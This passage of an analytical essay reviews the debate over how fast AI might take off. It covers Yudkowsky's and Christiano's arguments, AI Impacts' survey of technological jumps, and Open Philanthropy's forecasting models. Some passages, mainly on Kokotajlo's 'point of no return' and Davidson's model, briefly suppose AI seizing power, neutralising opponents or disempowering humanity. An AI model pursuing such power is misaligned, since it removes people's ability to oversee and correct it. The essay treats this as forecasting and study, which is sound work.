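That argument resembles Hanson's 2011 point about culture, and it considerably weakens the analogy. Yudkowsky is left with a narrower claim that is still hard to dismiss: there are designs in which a small change brings a very large gain in generality, and nobody can be sure that developers will reach such designs only in small steps. But developers test each model on a wide range of tasks and profit from any gain, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, so a large gain is less likely to go unnoticed for long.

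### A missing insight, or a threshold of generality

A second argument for sudden takeoff is that general intelligence needs some "secret sauce", a key insight without which AI remains limited. Christiano replied that technology rarely works this way and that successful applications of AI in particular had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked his opponents for their best historical examples of such insights.

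Yudkowsky's list included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, and the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He also named AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It astonished specialists in 2020 by combining many ideas that nobody else had managed to put together.

Christiano's position allows for new ideas. He later explained that a new method usually starts out worse than the one it replaces and needs work to catch up. In a small field nobody notices the new method until it pulls ahead, but in a large one people see it coming and invest heavily before then, so outsiders can track the progress of both methods. The argument therefore depends on the size of the field, and a field's boundaries are not always clear. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, though many were interested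 in balloons and airships. After any surprise, a gradualist could define the field narrowly enough to call it small.

A third argument concerns universality. A system is universal, in Christiano's sense, if it would reach arbitrarily high ability given enough time to learn by itself. Humans seem to have crossed this threshold and chimpanzees have not, so an AI might leap ahead when it crosses. Christiano thought that AI would cross early. If universality is so valuable, designers would accept slow and expensive systems to get it, and the first universal AIs would be weak in most other ways. He suspected that people could already have built one in 2018, but that it would have been far too slow to be worth building.

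Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that the first universal AIs would be weaker than humans, but he argued that this didn't mean they would stay weak for years. Their developers might give them a hundred times as much computing power as soon as they saw the result, and the systems could have abilities that early humans lacked, such as writing code. This is a fair objection to Christiano's 2018 argument. The progress of general-purpose language models since GPT-3 is more direct evidence on this question than anything either of them could cite at the time.

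### Mediocre self-improvement comes first

Christiano expected AI to do AI research and cause runaway growth. He did not think this would make takeoff sudden, because he expected AI that speeds up research a little to arrive first, followed by AI that speeds it up significantly, and then by AI that speeds it up radically. He saw the runaway growth as the next stage of a long historical pattern in which the economy grows faster as it gets larger.

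Yudkowsky replied "Oh, come on" and returned to the example of a nuclear pile from his 2013 paper. A pile behaves completely differently at a multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999. He also thought that "before" might mean very little time. Humans took 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is very short on an evolutionary scale. He suggested that AI might take a month, or perhaps an hour.

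The comparison with a pile is weaker than it looks, because factors of 0.999 and 1.001 give very different results only after many generations. After 100 generations, the first leaves about 90 per cent of the original neutrons and the second gives about 111 per cent. At 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. That is very quick in a reactor, but if each generation were an AI model that took a month to build, doubling would take 58 years.

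Alexander asked whether an AI could do part of the research before it could do all of it. He was sure that it could, since in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. If AI did half the work of a project instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, the project would go twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. In this model, there is no jump when the last human leaves, but the gains become very steep towards the end. The speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether AI takes years or weeks to go from half the work to nearly all of it. Christiano's essay gives no estimate of that. The argument is still current. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is improving itself but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

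### Is world output the right thing to measure?

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a problem with the four-year test. AI might improve steadily for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, so its effect would barely show in the output figures until it was about to take over. Christiano answered in the comments with a simple model that assumes AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. He asked how fast AI output can grow before the test fails.

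Let human output grow by 3 per cent a year and let AI output multiply by *g* each year. At the start of the first year in which total output doubles, call human output 1 and AI output *a*. Then

1.03 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), so *a* = 0.97 / (*g* − 2)

Four years before the start of the doubling year, total output was 1/1.03⁴ + *a*/*g*⁴. If output at least doubled over those four years, the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense.

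| | AI output triples each year | AI output grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total output in the four years before | 6%, 10%, 23%, 52% | 3%, 3%, 4%, 14% |
| AI output as a share of human output when the doubling year begins | 97% | 12% |
| Total growth over those four years | 2.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Christiano's test | passed | failed |

The dividing line is about 3.2-fold growth a year. AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both cases, so a takeoff can count as fast under the test even without a discontinuity. In the tenfold case, people watching the economy would get one year of clearly unusual growth as a warning.

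Christiano thought that AI's economic output was growing more than threefold a year when he wrote the comment, which by itself would suggest a fast takeoff. But he expected several things to make takeoff slower. Humans and AI systems working together usually produce more than the sum of their separate outputs, so weaker AI can contribute earlier. Research also needs computers and experiments as well as labour, and investment cannot keep growing at its recent pace. However, takeoff could be faster if AI workers went overwhelmingly into AI research, where a few million of them could have a large effect long before there were billions.

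Measured output can also miss large changes when they affect only part of what people buy. Suppose half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper to produce and the other half does not change. The whole basket then costs 55 per cent of what it did, so the same resources buy about 1.8 times as much. If the first half became 10,000 times cheaper instead, that figure would rise only to 2.0.

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that people concerned with AI risk care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to affect the outcome, and that this could easily come before growth accelerates. The abilities that let an AI seize power may differ from those that make an economy grow, and an AI that only needs to neutralise its opponents may act faster than firms can bring a product to market.

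Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, so it was already fairly clear who would control much of the world. But world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He proposed judging takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether there are smaller accidents to learn from, whether people take the risk seriously and whether power is spread among many actors. He acknowledged that these are harder to measure than output.

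When Christiano and Kokotajlo discussed whether the point of no return might come before economic growth accelerated, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. He thought firms would be able to develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so each generation would affect the economy before a substantially better one replaced it. Kokotajlo did not claim that the point of no return would definitely come first, only that it was loosely linked to output. That seems right, and it means that even a confirmed four-year doubling of output would not show that people still had time to act.

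### How confident was Christiano?

In the essay, Christiano gave a fast takeoff, by his own test, a probability of 30 per cent, and in 2022 Astral Codex Ten reported that he still put it at about a third. In his comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, which is undated in the copy on GreaterWrong, he raised this to between 40 and 50 per cent. Nearly all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary, such as AI output growing a little too quickly in the model above. His estimate for the more extreme jump that MIRI had in mind had fallen below 10 per cent.

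He had also meant the four-year threshold to have no historical precedent. AI Impacts checked it against estimates of past output and found exceptions between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, when farming was spreading. Christiano accepted the correction, although he doubted the figures.

### Other gradualists in 2018 and 2019

AI Impacts published a review of the arguments for a sudden jump in the same month as Christiano's essay and was not convinced by them either. The following year K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who was best known for his work on nanotechnology, published a report called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He questioned the assumption that superintelligence would be a single agent. Developers could instead build a large and growing collection of AI services, each doing a limited task. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI would speed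 up AI research without any system rewriting itself.

Drexler's picture permits very fast progress. It differs from Yudkowsky's mainly in that the feedback runs through the whole research process, where people can direct it at many points. Christiano's argument does not depend on this assumption and would apply just as well to a series of increasingly capable general agents, which is closer to what the leading companies have since tried to build.

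Matthew Barnett, who was writing about AI forecasting on the forum LessWrong, tried to clarify the vocabulary in a December 2019 post called *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*. He called a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as one would have predicted by extrapolating from earlier progress. He argued that such a takeoff could be very quick, could involve recursive self-improvement or leave one actor far more powerful than the others, and did not require Hanson's brain emulations. Barnett's definition avoids the main difficulty with Christiano's, because smooth tenfold growth counts as continuous however late it shows up in world output. But it requires people to agree on which past trend to extrapolate.

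## How often has technology jumped far ahead of its trend?

Yudkowsky supported his case with inventions such as nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and Christiano replied that such sudden advances are exceptional. A handful of examples can't show who is right. In 2015 AI Impacts began a more systematic search for past jumps, and Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo carried out most of it.

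### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from questions on Facebook and Quora, image searches for abrupt graphs, and a public bounty. The science magazine *Discover* reported payments of $50 to $500 per example.

The researchers then needed a measure for each case. A new cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, might change how much cotton one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of injuries. The researchers preferred measures that people cared about and that had available data. They excluded measures that could be contrived to contain a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to Grace's street.

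Next, for each series of records, they estimated how fast progress had been before each new record. They treated growth as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. They then worked out how many years of progress the new record represented at the old rate, and subtracted the years that had passed since the previous record.

Suppose a quantity has been growing by 2 per cent a year and suddenly rises eightfold. The number of years *n* that the old trend would have needed satisfies 1.02^*n* = 8, so

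*n* = ln 8 / ln 1.02 ≈ 105

If a quantity that has been growing by 2 per cent a year suddenly rises eightfold, it has jumped about 105 years of progress at its earlier rate. If the previous record was already five years old, the discontinuity is 100 years. The answer also depends on the assumed curve. If the quantity had been rising by a fixed amount each year, equal to 2 per cent of its size just before the jump, the same eightfold rise would equal 350 years of progress.

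AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it put a technology 10 to 100 years ahead of its trend, and large if it was further ahead. Many of the data series were short or noisy, so a new record could be far from the trend's best estimate without being very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and called those that did "robust".

### What the search found

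Grace (2020) announced the results for 37 trends in April 2020 (or 38, according to the post's own summary and the project's main page). Ten events caused large, robust jumps. Five more caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years, among them the Eiffel Tower and the Fairey Delta 2, an experimental jet. Another 48 events put some trend at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier trend was too unclear for this to be remarkable.

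The main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), gives larger totals because it counts jumps as well as the events that caused them. It lists 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. These came from 63 events, the sum of Grace's 10, 5 and 48. One event can cause several jumps. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, broke the speed records for both passengers and military payloads. AI Impacts considered only 20 of the jumps robust, meaning clear departures from a trend, and 14 of those were large. The figure of 39 therefore includes 25 jumps that were not robust.

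| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |
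| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 10 to 25, not robust |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | Under 10 |
| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | Under 10 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. On these rounded figures, reaching that strength would have taken some 5,600 years of exponential growth or about three million years of linear growth. The size of the jump depends heavily on which trend is assumed, but it is enormous either way. However, AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

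Grace suggested several reasons for the jump. Fission was a new source of energy, far more concentrated than any chemical one, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass to work. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A reader of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a transcript from the 2021 MIRI conversations, added that nuclear engineers had the theory before they built anything. Thomas Savery's steam engine came 126 years before Sadi Carnot's theory of how efficient such engines could be, and early steam engines were very poor. AI developers seem closer to Savery's position, since they have no theory for predicting what a new model will be able to do.

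The first transatlantic telegraph cable was less impressive than its 2,085-year jump ahead of trend suggests. Ships had taken over a week to carry a message across the Atlantic. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and it failed after about a month. Grace calculated that a ship would have been faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words.

The Atlantic flight better shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of around 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it could have crossed the ocean. But aircraft couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed appeared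 in the Atlantic record at once.

Intercontinental missiles also jumped far ahead of the trend in speed in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace pointed out that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

Some famous inventions caused no such break. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time doctors started using penicillin, but the steepest fall began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. The drug it replaced was apparently almost as effective, though much more unpleasant to take. Whitney's cotton gin improved on earlier machines, but American cotton production grew about as fast before it as after.

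Fifteen of the trends also had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace described this pattern as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds in general, people who see a jump should expect faster progress to follow rather than assume that the old trend will resume.

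### How common are jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained a large, robust jump. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, so this share is not an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts called its figures a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends. Even that bound is rough, because the team covered only part of the history of some trends and may have rejected real jumps that were poorly recorded.

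On average, a trend had only about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in the average trend. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher who had contributed to the project, tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their discontinuities. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He classed 12 of the 50 (24 per cent) as having big discontinuities, including aviation, printing, radar, aluminium and the transistor.

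These were quick personal judgements, and some are doubtful. Sempere's candidate for a jump in transistors was the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits possible. Commenters on the 2021 transcript replied that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and that computations per dollar kept rising at about the same rate when it appeared. A member of the AI Impacts team found that the project had already investigated eight of Sempere's technologies. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts had confirmed a discontinuity in only three.

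Sempere had allowed for errors like this. He assumed that a thorough investigation would confirm a third of his big jumps as large and robust, which gives 4 technologies out of 50, or roughly 10 per cent. Leaving out printing, the big jumps came on average 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. From this he estimated that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year, and that a technology picked at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance. The second figure matches AI Impacts' rate, but both depend so much on judgement that the match only weakly confirms them.

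Kokotajlo checked estimates of past world output against Christiano's takeoff test and found only two exceptions to gradual growth. The clearer one is the thousand years after 4000 BC, when output doubled even though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. The industrial revolution was gradual by this standard. But nobody measured output in 4000 BC, and the estimates for the earlier exception, around the beginning of farming, are thousands of years apart.

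### Is there a special reason to expect a jump in AI?

A low rate of sudden jumps in technology generally would matter little if AI were unusual. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviewed the reasons to think it is. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.) In AI Impacts' introductory post, *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace said the debate had been disappointing because so few people had changed anyone else's mind. She hoped a written collection of the arguments would help.

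AI Impacts was unconvinced but described the question as open. Besides the comparison with chimpanzees, these were the most important arguments:

- **A single algorithm.** If intelligence depends on one simple idea, whoever finds it might make enormous progress in one step. AI Impacts replied that people had discovered many simple things before and jumps were still rare.
- **Cheap copying.** Once a developer has one AGI, it can quickly run a huge number. AI Impacts pointed out that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but it replaces a slightly worse player that is already on them. Copying can therefore amplify a jump but does not explain how one would start.
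- **Uneven skills.** A machine that has to match people at every part of a job before it can replace them will by then be far better at some parts. A car that is safe enough to drive itself everywhere may be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answered that new machines usually help people with part of a job first.
- **Self-improvement.** Like Hanson, AI Impacts thought that feedback loops rarely come to dominate, and it wanted a specific reason to expect an exceptional one. It said that quantitative models showing very fast growth could change its mind.

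The team's later findings strengthen the argument from uneven skills. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped because aircraft speed didn't count until aircraft had enough range to make the crossing. Four of the ten events with large, robust jumps involved the speed of carrying people, weapons or messages across that ocean. AI Impacts' answer still has some force, because half an Atlantic crossing is useless, whereas an AI that does half a job can be valuable. It has less force for tasks that fail unless every step succeeds, such as a long, unsupervised research project.

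The 2018 review also relied on an "extremely low base rate" of jumps across all technologies. At the time, AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. AI Impacts kept the phrase when it updated the page in May 2020, a month after Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she used to think.

In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky said that the review had already raised the level of the debate a lot, but that many steps, including the reply to the comparison with chimpanzees, needed more detail.

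### Choosing what to measure

The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was further ahead of its trend in weight than in length. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long data series for ships in general, so it used the trend for British warships, which put the *Great Eastern* about 400 years early. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere looked at length instead. The ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and no one built a longer one for 41 years. He called this a discontinuity of about 40 years.

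The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial failure. It never filled its holds, and its owners sold it after years of losses. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had produced a huge jump in size without a comparable jump in usefulness. This pattern seems common. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend among trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and 0.7 among the others. None of the six trends that tracked a product's overall performance contained a large jump.

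This fits Christiano's view that people improve gradually at whatever they are directly trying to achieve. But six trends are a small sample, and a jump in overall value is harder to detect because value is harder to measure. One commenter on Sempere's post also observed that a jump in any strategically significant ability would be enough to matter for AI risk, even if AI as a whole improved smoothly.

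Measuring jumps in years also makes large ones look small in a field that moves as fast as AI. An eightfold rise equals 105 years of progress if the trend is 2 per cent a year, but only three years if the quantity doubles annually, which is too few for AI Impacts to report as a discontinuity. Another commenter imagined a secret American project that had spent a trillion dollars on AI by 2020, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. It would have cost 10,000 times as much as its rivals, yet been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. Such a project might well gain a decisive strategic advantage. A lack of ten-year jumps in AI would therefore be much less reassuring than a lack of them in shipbuilding.

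### Choosing what to compare AI with

How likely a jump seems depends on whether AI is one technology among many, as in Sempere's list, or a change to the whole economy, as Hanson thought. Most individual technologies never have a large, robust jump, whereas each of Hanson's changes of growth mode made the economy grow over a hundred times as fast.

A commenter on the 2021 transcript objected that Sempere's 24 per cent covers a technology's entire development, so even if AI is an ordinary technology, the figure is not the chance of a jump near human level. Sempere had adjusted his estimates for AI, giving a 30 per cent chance of a large, robust jump at some point and, if there is one, a chance of about 2 per cent that it comes in any given year. He said that he had not derived these numbers in a principled way. Taken literally, they imply a roughly 5 per cent chance of such a jump in any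 particular decade.

The investigation included only two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years. No technology had ever done most of the research on its own successors, so AI Impacts had no such case to include. Sempere accepted that his probabilities might apply only while humans are doing the research. Because history has no close comparison for recursive self-improvement, forecasts of it have to rely on evidence about AI research.

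### Smooth in hindsight

According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky also objected that progress that looks smooth in hindsight may not have looked smooth at the time. The *Great Eastern* supports his objection. Warship sizes before 1870 fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards infinity. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of this curve, so the jump almost disappears. But the same curve implied that ships would become infinitely large in the late 1860s, so it would have been useless for predicting what came next. It took about forty years for anyone to build a ship that was bigger by most measures.

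The intercontinental missile is a counterexample, because people could have followed the relevant trend beforehand. Both cases suggest judging a smooth curve by whether someone could have chosen it in advance and used it to forecast correctly.

A commenter on Sempere's post called the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for thinking about AI risk. He argued that with enough digging, someone can find a smooth graph for nearly anything, including the industrial revolution and the coronavirus pandemic. He proposed asking whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond, as the effects of European ships were for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not smoothed over his cases in this way. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, but he still counted it as a jump because it developed so fast, and German submarines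 became much less effective once the Allies deployed it.

Governments and safety researchers need to know whether they will have time to react, and the commenter's test is closer to that question. AI Impacts' data cannot be used to answer it, because the team recorded when each advance happened and not what people at the time had expected.

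## What did Open Philanthropy's forecasting reports assume about takeoff?

Open Philanthropy's researchers looked for evidence in the inputs to AI rather than in the history of other technologies. They asked how much computing power advanced AI would need, how quickly that power was getting cheaper, and how much of the research AI could do itself.

Between 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy produced four reports relevant to the dispute. All four treat progress as smooth, but only the last is mainly about takeoff. Its median forecast was that AI would take about three years to go from a point where it can do a fifth of people's mental work to one where it can do all of it.

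### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 169-page draft on when transformative AI would arrive. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, explains her method: she estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, then worked out when a developer could afford them.

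No one knew how many operations were needed, so Cotra took her estimates from biology. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the human brain does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. She started from 10¹⁵ and assumed that an artificial network would be a tenth as efficient, and so would need 10¹⁶. At roughly ten operations per parameter, such a network would have 10¹⁵ parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3.

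The cost of training it depends on what Cotra called the horizon, meaning how long the model must act before it can learn whether it did well. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, but the founder of a company may have to wait ten years. She considered three horizons and added three other ways of estimating the total:

| Anchor | Operations needed to train the model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
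| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The childhood figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10²⁰ animals by 10⁵ operations a second each and by 10¹⁶ seconds. She treated every animal as a nematode worm because the others barely affect the total. The weights add up to 90 per cent, leaving some probability that none of these amounts would be enough.

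In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The cost of an operation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the number of operations needed every two or three years. The largest training budget would rise to a billion dollars by 2025 and then double every two years. Putting this together, she gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. When Alexander changed several weights and growth rates to match his own views, the median moved only to about 2065.

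This model assumes gradual progress rather than deriving it. Its projections for prices, budgets and algorithms don't depend on what AI can do, so AI never speeds up its own development. The model produces a date but doesn't describe the years just before or after it, so its median of 2052 isn't evidence for either a slow or a fast takeoff. Cotra thought that transformative AI was more likely to come from many interacting systems, as the industrial revolution came from many inventions, than from one enormous training run. She modelled the single run because it was a useful bound.

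In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because an early version of the takeoff model described below had convinced her.

### Two reports on economic growth

In 2020, David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, fitted a single equation to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. Hanson had modeled economic growth as a series of exponential eras. In Roodman's model, growth speeds up continuously because a larger economy grows faster, and random shocks push output above or below its path.

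Suppose the growth rate rises with the square root of output. Each doubling then takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 25 years, the tenth takes about 1.1 years, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. In Roodman's fitted model, the median for that date was 2047. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, though he did not believe output would become infinite.

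A curve like this always passes Christiano's test, since output doubles over four years well before it first doubles in one. That follows from Roodman's choice of a smooth equation, so his fit can't rule out a sudden change caused by something that has never happened before.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked in 2021 whether AI could push growth in world output above 30 per cent a year by 2100. For most of history, he argued, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI that could replace workers would restore it, because firms can turn output into more AI workers. Davidson concluded that such growth was plausible but far from certain, because regulation, physical limits or tasks that AI cannot do might hold it back. Like Roodman's model,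 this one describes what capable AI would do to the economy and doesn't show how quickly AI would become capable.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson addressed that question in a 2023 draft report. He kept Cotra's idea that AI ability depends on effective compute. Unlike hers, his model has hardware and algorithms improve faster when people spend more on research, and has AI do a growing share of that research before it can do all of it. He saw the model as one way to quantify the ideas in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on returns to cognitive investment.

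He measured takeoff from the time AI can readily do 20 per cent of the economy's mental work, weighted by economic value, to the time it can readily do 100 per cent. "Readily" means a firm could profitably hand over the task after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Tasks count whether or not firms have handed them over.

The length of takeoff then depends mostly on two numbers. One is the gap in effective compute between the 20 per cent system and the 100 per cent system, which Davidson put at a factor of 10,000. The other is how fast effective compute grows while developers are crossing the gap. If it multiplies by *g* each year, then

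years of takeoff = log(gap) / log(*g*)

| Gap in effective compute | Fivefold growth a year | Tenfold growth a year | Hundredfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 100 million times | 11.4 years | 8 years | 4 years |

Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and thought a hundredfold was possible. Effective compute has to grow about 22-fold a year on average to cross a 10,000-fold gap in three years. Narrowing the gap to 10-fold makes takeoff a quarter as long at any given growth rate.

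Davidson used the comparison with chimpanzees as an argument for a narrow gap. A network made three times larger, as the human brain is compared with a chimpanzee's, would normally also train on three times as much data, so it would need roughly ten times the compute. If a chimpanzee could not do 20 per cent of human work even with the best possible training, then a tenfold increase in compute might be all that separates the two levels of AI. Davidson also noted that it is hard to automate a fifth of a job when all its parts depend on one another. Firms usually need decades to reorganise work around a machine, and a short takeoff would not give them that long.

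The case for a wide gap is that machines are often extremely good at some tasks and useless at others. Machines may have taken over more than 80 per cent of the mental work people did in 1700, most of it in farming, while remaining far from able to do the rest. AI might similarly manage tasks with plenty of data and easily checked answers long before it could manage everything else. The chimpanzee comparison misses this unevenness because it puts intelligence on a single scale.

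Davidson's median estimate for training AGI was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. If AGI is much easier than that, there is less room for a wide gap between today's AI and AGI, so takeoff should be faster. His probabilities, all of which assume that AGI arrives by 2100, were:

| Takeoff takes less than | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research only | Tasks across the economy, if AGI needs about 10³¹ operations |
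|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | | |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower when measured only by AI research because the starting point comes earlier. Davidson expected AI to automate a fifth of that research before it could do a fifth of the work in the whole economy. He warned that his probabilities were not robust, especially the 10 per cent he gave to a takeoff of less than three months. He also expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a year unless people chose to go more slowly.

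### How partial automation speeds things up

Davidson thought that AI able to do 20 per cent of the economy's mental work would make AI research at least 1.3 times as fast, and perhaps 1.8 times as fast if it had already automated 40 per cent of research tasks. Alexander's assumption that AI does its share of the work instantly gives similar figures of 1.25 and 1.67. In Davidson's simulations, takeoff took about two and a half times as long without automation.

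The gain also depends on how much the remaining tasks hold up the work. Davidson used a standard economic formula for this, in which the total output from many tasks is

*Y* = (average of *x*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *x* is the amount of each task that gets done and ρ (rho) controls how well plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI does half the tasks in unlimited amounts, while people do the other half as before. With ρ at −0.5, the value Davidson is reported to have used for research, output can at most quadruple. At −2, it can rise only 1.4-fold. (People who move from the automated tasks to the others would add to this.) An economy full of AI researchers could therefore still spend much of its time waiting for chips or for training runs to finish.

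Davidson also gave an example of how fast software could improve once AI can do all the research on algorithms. He assumed that doubling the efficiency of AI software now takes 20,000 good researchers two years, or 40,000 researcher-years, and that it will be 100 times as hard by the time AGI arrives, which makes four million researcher-years. If training the first AGI takes 10³² operations over four months, its developer has hardware that can do about 10²⁵ operations a second. A tenth of that could run 100 million copies, each using 10¹⁶ operations a second. Dividing four million researcher-years among 100 million copies gives a doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson put it at about a month. The example assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without getting in one another's way.

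### Continuous, but not necessarily slow

Davidson assumed in this model that AI improves continuously as effective compute grows. The simulations leave out almost every kind of jump, though they allow for a very small gap between the two levels. He put the chance of a jump of more than ten years' progress near human level at only about 6 per cent.

The length of takeoff, by contrast, is a result rather than an assumption. Davidson thought Christiano had argued well that takeoff would be continuous, but he wanted to show that a continuous takeoff could still be very quick. He put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 15 per cent if progress was continuous, and 25 per cent overall. Roughly half of his probability for such a short takeoff came from scenarios without a jump.

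The model also quantified Christiano's claim that slower takeoff means faster progress. If the difficulty of AGI stays fixed, shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three years, because useful AI has less time to help with the research.

Davidson expected the economy to change more slowly than AI's abilities. He guessed that firms would need around ten years to go from using AI for 20 per cent of tasks to using it for more than 95 per cent, if people kept it under control. He gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it became able to disempower humanity. Kokotajlo had raised this possibility as an objection to measuring takeoff by economic output.

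The model's results depend heavily on its inputs. With Davidson's preferred values, AGI arrives around 2043. Kokotajlo used a training requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ operations, a gap of 100 and software that improves twice as readily in response to research. With his values, AI automates 4 per cent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 per cent in 2026, and progress becomes explosive in mid-2028. The model is useful for showing what each belief implies, but its date and speed come mainly from numbers that nobody had measured.

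One early reader worried that the method would imply too much if applied to the industrial revolution, which might also have automated 70 per cent or more of earlier work. Davidson agreed about the industrial revolution but did not think it undermined the report. He accepted that the model was weak on profits. It assumes that investment rises once enough people see what AI is worth, without testing whether developers could earn the money back.

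### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

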